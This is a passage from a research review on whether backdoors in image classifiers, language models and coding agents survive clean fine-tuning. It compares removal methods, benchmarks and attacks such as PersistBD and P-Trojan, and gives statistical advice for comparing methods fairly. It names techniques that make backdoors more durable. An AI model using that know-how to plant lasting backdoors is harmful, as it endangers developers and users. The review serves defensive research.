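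$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{D}^{(l)} - S_{C}^{(l)}}{1 - S_{C}^{(l)}} .$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. Many cleaned networks had a high coefficient even though their attack success rate was close to zero, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors in these networks were dormant.

Some of the similarity the coefficient measures may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the cleaned network starts from the backdoored one and inherits most of its structure, while the clean network was trained separately. Measuring the same similarity on neurons that do not respond to the trigger would show how much is unrelated. A network may also still detect the trigger without this affecting the label it outputs. Internal activity can therefore show where a remnant of the backdoor might be, but only testing the output can show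 whether it matters.

Zhu and colleagues ran such a test by making small changes to the original triggers. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over six removal methods and seven attacks rose from 17% to 94%. The same procedure also worked on many networks that had never had a backdoor, so the increase does not prove that the backdoors had survived.

| Test | Attacker's access | Success on clean networks | Success on cleaned networks |
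|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full view of the weights | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queries only | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Full view of the weights | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Queries only | 14.0% | 40.8% |

Image classifiers are vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes to their input images even without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, this general weakness could account for most of the attack's success. The gaps of 27 to 31 points on Tiny ImageNet are better evidence that the cleaned networks had an additional weakness. A successful attack harms the network's owner whatever its cause.

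Min and colleagues' method of altering inputs also fooled clean networks at first. After they changed it to prevent this, the ASR rose by 66 points on average in networks that had been backdoored and then cleaned, and stayed low in networks that had never been backdoored. This separates the two groups more clearly, though the low rate in the never-backdoored networks is partly a result of the change. Neither this study nor Zhu and colleagues' attack using altered triggers shows that the *original* trigger would start working again after clean fine-tuning.

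### What an average of 4.41% supports

A low average ASR across many backdoors can hide individual ones that still work. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Locphylax, a removal method for defenders who do not know the trigger. The defender plants two backdoors of their own, trains the model to represent them similarly, and then trains it to respond normally to both. The defender expects the hidden backdoor to merge with the planted ones and disappear with them.

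Lin and colleagues report that Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across three models and three triggers. The target behaviour was adding "Aha" to the start of an answer about a film review.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.64% | 7.50% | 8.25% |
| Phrase | 9.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Long passage | 7.80% | 1.25% | 5.00% |

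The individual results range from 0% to 9.20%, and no trigger is the easiest to remove in every model. Locphylax did better on average than the alternatives in the study. Testing a single trigger can be misleading. In Mistral-7B, ordinary clean SFT left an ASR of 1.6% for the one-word trigger, 22.8% for the phrase and 100% for the long passage, so a test with only the one-word trigger would have suggested that clean SFT was enough.

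The researchers measured the ASR only for triggers they knew, although the defender in these tests did not know them. How far the result extends to other triggers depends on how well the tested ones represent them. All nine combinations ended with an ASR below 10%. If they were a random sample of what defenders will face, then by the formula for zero successes, up to 28% of other combinations could still end above 10%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the nine results share three triggers and the researchers chose them deliberately.

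Some of the zeros also come from small tests. In one experiment, the backdoor made the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Locphylax brought the ASR to 0% in both models, but the study describes only 26 examples for this attack, and most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/26. If the test used only those 26, a backdoor with a true success rate of almost 11% could still have produced no successes. Lin and colleagues also don't report how quickly the cleaned models relearn their backdoors, so even a well-measured zero wouldn't show whether a backdoor is erased or dormant.

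An additional test on Llama-3-8B used a particular sentence structure in harmful requests as the trigger. After Locphylax, the ASR was 23.07%, about five times the headline average of 4.41%. The target behaviour and the data differed from the main experiment, so the trigger may not be the only reason for the higher figure. The study also gives no ASR for this backdoor before removal. Still, an attacker can choose the trigger and would prefer one that survives. For a defender who expects such an attacker, the 23.07% is more informative than the average, and an untested trigger could have an even higher ASR.

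## When does a difference between two methods mean that one is more persistent?

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the setting for testing it. If one team reports a persistence ratio of 100% and another reports 50%, the gap may come from their models, data or clean fine-tuning. When one team tests both attacks, some of these differences disappear, but the result can still mislead if the team put more work into its own method or trained each model only once.

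### Attacks tested in their inventors' own settings

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) measured how much the experimental setup affects the success of attacks on image classifiers. They rebuilt four published attacks, tested each under conditions close to the original ones, and then changed one condition at a time. They did not fine-tune the poisoned networks on clean data afterwards, so they did not measure persistence. But a persistence ratio starts from an ASR measured in a particular setup, so it is also sensitive to these conditions.

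Two of the four attacks plant backdoors, and both use poisoned images that keep their correct labels. The original test of the "clean-label" attack trained a whole network on the poisoned data and used a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. The original test of the "hidden-trigger" attack was very different. It retrained only the last layer of a finished network and used a trigger of 8 by 8 pixels, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. When the researchers added standard image preparation, including random flips and crops, success fell to 1% for the clean-label attack and 11% for the hidden-trigger attack, which reversed their order but left neither much of a threat.

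The size of the training set also reversed the order. In the table, the attacker always poisons 1% of the images.

| Training images | Poisoned images | Clean-label attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% |

The hidden-trigger attack looks far better with 10,000 images, and the clean-label attack looks far better with 50,000. But each attack was still run in its own setup, so the table doesn't show which is better at any size. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same setup for both, neither attack succeeded more than 10% of the time at any size.

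That common setup was the study's main proposal. Every attack starts from the same randomly drawn images, poisons the same number of images, and may change each pixel only slightly. Backdoor attacks use a 5-by-5-pixel trigger. All attacks target the same networks, trained in the same way, only some of which the attacker has seen. Most results are averages over 100 trials, because the original papers had used as few as ten.

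Even a common protocol did not produce a single ranking. Bullseye Polytope, an attack that works without a trigger, succeeded 2% of the time when the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% for another attack, Witches' Brew. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32%. The Tiny ImageNet comparison rests on only 25 trials, so Bullseye Polytope's lead there may be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain its rise from 2% to 44%. A common protocol makes a comparison fair within one setting, but the result may not hold in another.

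### Which benchmarks test survival?

Several later benchmarks standardise attacks on a larger scale, but they mostly test the backdoor at release. *BackdoorBench* is the main exception. In its main evaluation, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on image classifiers against 16 defences, at five poisoning rates, with the same basic training for each network. One defence is plain fine-tuning on clean images, equal in number to 5% of the training set, so the benchmark measures ASR both at release and after clean fine-tuning. The clean images come from the original task, so the test resembles an attempt to remove the backdoor more than a user adapting the model to a new task.

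These results also show that comparing methods at a single poisoning rate can mislead. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In the clean-label attack, with 5% of the images poisoned, the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little left to change. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning then moved the weights much further and damaged the backdoor.

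The explanation is plausible, but 10% may be a special case for this attack. The attack poisons only images of the target class, and each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at 10% the network probably never saw that class without the trigger. Either way, comparing this attack with another at 10% could give a quite different result from comparing them at 5%.

In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 attacks on language models in more than 1,300 experiments. They fixed the poisoning rate at 10% for the text-classification datasets and used the same number of test examples for each attack. Their main experiments measure ASR, clean accuracy and the response to false triggers, but do not include any later training on clean data. They acknowledge that the benchmark offers little support for testing defences. Five of the attacks put poisoned material in the prompt or in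 documents that the model retrieves, without changing the model's weights, so they produce no backdoored model that could be tested for persistence.

Rankings in *ELBA-Bench* can also change with the model. On a task that sorts encyclopedia entries by subject, the Trojan Plugin attack had an ASR of 98.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 7.9% for ordinary poisoning. In the 13-billion-parameter version, Trojan Plugin had an ASR of 7.9%, compared with 20.6% for ordinary poisoning. These large changes might come from model size or from differences between training runs.

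Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, which covers eight attacks on seven open language models. It groups the attacks by whether the attacker poisons data, edits weights, manipulates written reasoning or alters the model's internal activity. Liu and colleagues list its attacks, datasets and models but don't mention tests after further training, so it's unclear from their description whether *BackdoorLLM* measures persistence. Much of the evidence on which language-model backdoors last longest comes instead from papers that propose one of the attacks being compared.

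### P-Trojan against PersistBD

Zhan and colleagues make the most direct such comparison in their work on coding agents. Their method, PersistBD, trains an already backdoored model a little further without changing the trigger, and it produced the strengthened backdoors described earlier. P-Trojan, from Cui and colleagues, changes the trigger instead, so Zhan and colleagues could also combine the two methods. The table gives the ASR of their 7-billion-parameter agent on 100 triggered inputs after clean SFT.

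| Trigger | Ordinary planting | Planting plus PersistBD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code comment | 40% | 80% |
| Trigger found by P-Trojan | 52% | 100% |

PersistBD leads P-Trojan by 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 41 if we treat the samples as independent, so the choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain the lead. P-Trojan's 12-point lead over the ordinary backdoor is less certain because its interval, about −2 to 26, includes zero.

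The data are a bigger problem than the test inputs. This comparison used the team's earlier split, in which the attacker's data and the developer's SFT set shared 470 examples. PersistBD uses clean examples to estimate how the developer's training will move the weights, so the overlap could have helped it. PersistBD still beat the ordinary backdoor on the later split, which had no shared tasks, but Zhan and colleagues did not test P-Trojan on that split. We can't compare P-Trojan's 52% on the earlier split with PersistBD's 74% on the later one, because the ordinary backdoor's ASR halved between the two and P-Trojan's might have changed as well.

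### When a rival adapts the method

P-Trojan's 52% is also far below the 99% to 100% that its inventors, Cui and colleagues, reported in their main results. When they attached the backdoor to arithmetic problems instead of film reviews, the ASR in their 1.5-billion-parameter model was 100% after both rounds of clean fine-tuning. It was also 100% after a user retrained a film-review classifier to give five grades instead of two.

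A coding agent is a much harder setting for P-Trojan. Cui and colleagues put the trigger at the end of a short prompt, where the model reads it just before answering. In the agent, the trigger is in a comment somewhere in a long record of code and commands. P-Trojan may be less durable in this setting, or the adapted version may have lost whatever made the original work.

Two checks would help separate these explanations. Researchers could first repeat the film-review experiment with the adapted code, which should reach nearly 100%. They could then measure the similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients in the agent, which the trigger search is meant to make high. If the search hardly raises it, the 52% reflects a failed search and is weak evidence about what P-Trojan could do with a better one.

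Tuning was probably unequal too. Zhan and colleagues chose PersistBD's settings separately for each size of agent (the weight on the backdoor loss, for example, was 5 in the smallest agent and 30 in the others), but they describe no such tuning for P-Trojan. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, PersistBD also added 500 training updates to the 1,000 that planted the original backdoor. Giving the ordinary and P-Trojan backdoors 500 more updates of their usual training would show how much of PersistBD's lead comes from extra training alone.

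People know their own method best, so this imbalance doesn't suggest bad faith. It also appears in Cui and colleagues' paper, which kept BadEdit's original setup even though the models and the target reply were new.

Schwarzschild and colleagues show how much unequal treatment can matter. They compared two attacks without triggers, feature collision and convex polytope, on networks the attacker had not seen. An attacker can improve the odds of success by designing the poisoned images on several networks at once. The inventors of convex polytope had tried this with their own attack, and Schwarzschild and colleagues judged the inventors' comparison with feature collision incomplete. The results with 250 poisoned images were as follows.

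| Attack | Designed on one network | Designed on several networks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 17% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | 5% | 37% |

The improved convex polytope scores 37%, and the basic feature collision scores 17%. With the same improvements, feature collision scores 69%.

Tuning can make a method look more persistent without improving it. Suppose a method's final ASR varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the settings have no effect. If a team tries ten settings for its own method and reports the best result, that result will be about 15 points above the true mean on average. A rival method that the team runs only once doesn't get this upward bias. The team can remove the bias by retraining the chosen version with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs. Zhan and colleagues avoided it by choosing settings based on the attacker's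 data instead of the final ASR, although 128 of those records also appeared in the developer's SFT set in the earlier split.

### How much two training runs can differ

A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its data. Changing only the seed can greatly change the ASR. For the rare-string backdoor in the largest command-line agent that Hu and colleagues trained, the final ASR averaged 10.5% over three runs but ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Another attack with a true average of 15% would look less persistent if it were compared only with the 20.0% run, even though its average is higher.

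The spread was even wider in the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger. Its three runs ended at 24.4%, about 48% and 83.5%, for an average of 51.9%. Two laboratories that each trained this agent once could both measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor survives.

Relying on a single run can also lead to the wrong ranking of poisoning budgets. In the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the rare string, about 500,000 poisoned documents left an average ASR of 4.0% over three runs, while a single run with 50,000 ended at 20.8%. The single run also used 40 billion tokens of pretraining text instead of 100 billion, which may have raised its ASR. These results don't show that using a tenth as many poisoned documents makes a backdoor more durable.

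The lowest budgets for the largest agent show the same problem in more detail. Hu and colleagues trained one agent with 50,000 poisoned documents and another with 2,500.

| Poisoned documents | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After RL, trigger at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The agent with more poison had the higher ASR until RL, when the order reversed. The final gap is small enough to be due to the choice of prompts, but the agent with less poison was also ahead, with roughly 17 successes to 4, when the researchers moved the trigger to a random position in the same 1,000 tasks. It may therefore be the more dangerous of the two, and testing both agents on another 10,000 prompts could show whether it is. That test would not show that 2,500 poisoned documents generally work better than 50,000, because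 retraining with a different seed might reverse the order again.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Testing a model on more prompts gives a more exact ASR for that model. A claim about a *method* concerns all the models that the method might produce, and one model is a sample of one. Let $m$ be the number of training runs, $n$ the number of different prompts per run, $p$ the average ASR and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true ASR between runs. The standard error of the measured average is roughly

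$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}} .$$

Using more prompts shrinks only the second term. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger, $\sigma$ is about 30 percentage points, a rough estimate from only three runs. With an average ASR of 50%, the formula gives these results.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30.0 points |
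| 1 | 100,000 | 30.0 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points |

Using a hundred times as many prompts in one run does not visibly reduce the error, while using ten runs with only 100 prompts each cuts it by two thirds. For one run with 1,000 prompts, a confidence interval based on the prompts alone would be about 6 points wide, which makes the result look far more precise than it is.

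The number of runs a comparison needs depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ is 30 points, researchers would need about 36 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, about what Hu and colleagues' largest agent showed with the same trigger, three runs of each would be enough. Researchers can run a small pilot to find out which case applies.

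The part of the process that researchers repeat also matters. In tests of backdoor strength and gradient compatibility, Zhan and colleagues put each version of the model through clean SFT at least twice, but all the versions came from the same backdoored model. The repeats therefore measure variation from SFT but not from planting. To support a claim about an attack method, each run should begin with a newly planted backdoor.

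Researchers can compare two methods more precisely with only a few runs by pairing the runs. In each pair, both methods backdoor copies of the same clean model, and both copies are then fine-tuned on the same clean examples in the same order. The next pair uses a different order. The difference within each pair is then less affected by whether a round of fine-tuning happens to be easy or difficult for a backdoor to survive. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly gave every attack the same random selection of images.

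### A protocol for comparing methods

Before the final runs, researchers should fix the scoring rule, the test inputs, the number of attempts and the clean fine-tuning. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, on data the attacker could have. If a team adapts another team's attack, it should first reproduce the published result in the original setting. The final runs should use new seeds, and the report should include the results of every run, along with results for a reference model and performance on the user's new task.

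The table lists claims from narrowest to widest. The test of P-Trojan against PersistBD supports only the claim in the first row, separately for each of the four backdoored models in the test.

| Claim the design permits | What to match | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor in this model survived this fine-tuning. | Test inputs, scoring and attempts before and after | Only the fine-tuning | ASR and FTR before and after, with confidence intervals |
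| For this attacker, method A leaves a more dangerous model than method B. | Attacker's access, poisoning budget, target behaviour, tuning effort and clean fine-tuning | The method, with several newly planted models for each | Final ASR of every run, and how noticeable each trigger is |
| A's backdoors keep more of their initial strength than B's. | ASR at release (below 100%), target behaviour, trigger length and position, and clean fine-tuning | The method, with several newly planted models for each | Both ASRs, the persistence ratio and the backdoor loss at release for every run |
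| A's backdoors last longer than B's. | The same as in the row above | The method and the amount of clean training | A decay curve for every run |
| A's advantage comes from its trigger, or from its training. | Poisoning budget, number of updates and clean fine-tuning | Every combination of trigger and training method, with several runs each | ASR at release and after fine-tuning for every combination |
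| A is generally more persistent than B. | Within each setting, the same as for the third claim | Models, tasks, fine-tuning data, learning rates and kinds of training | The result in every setting, including those where B wins |
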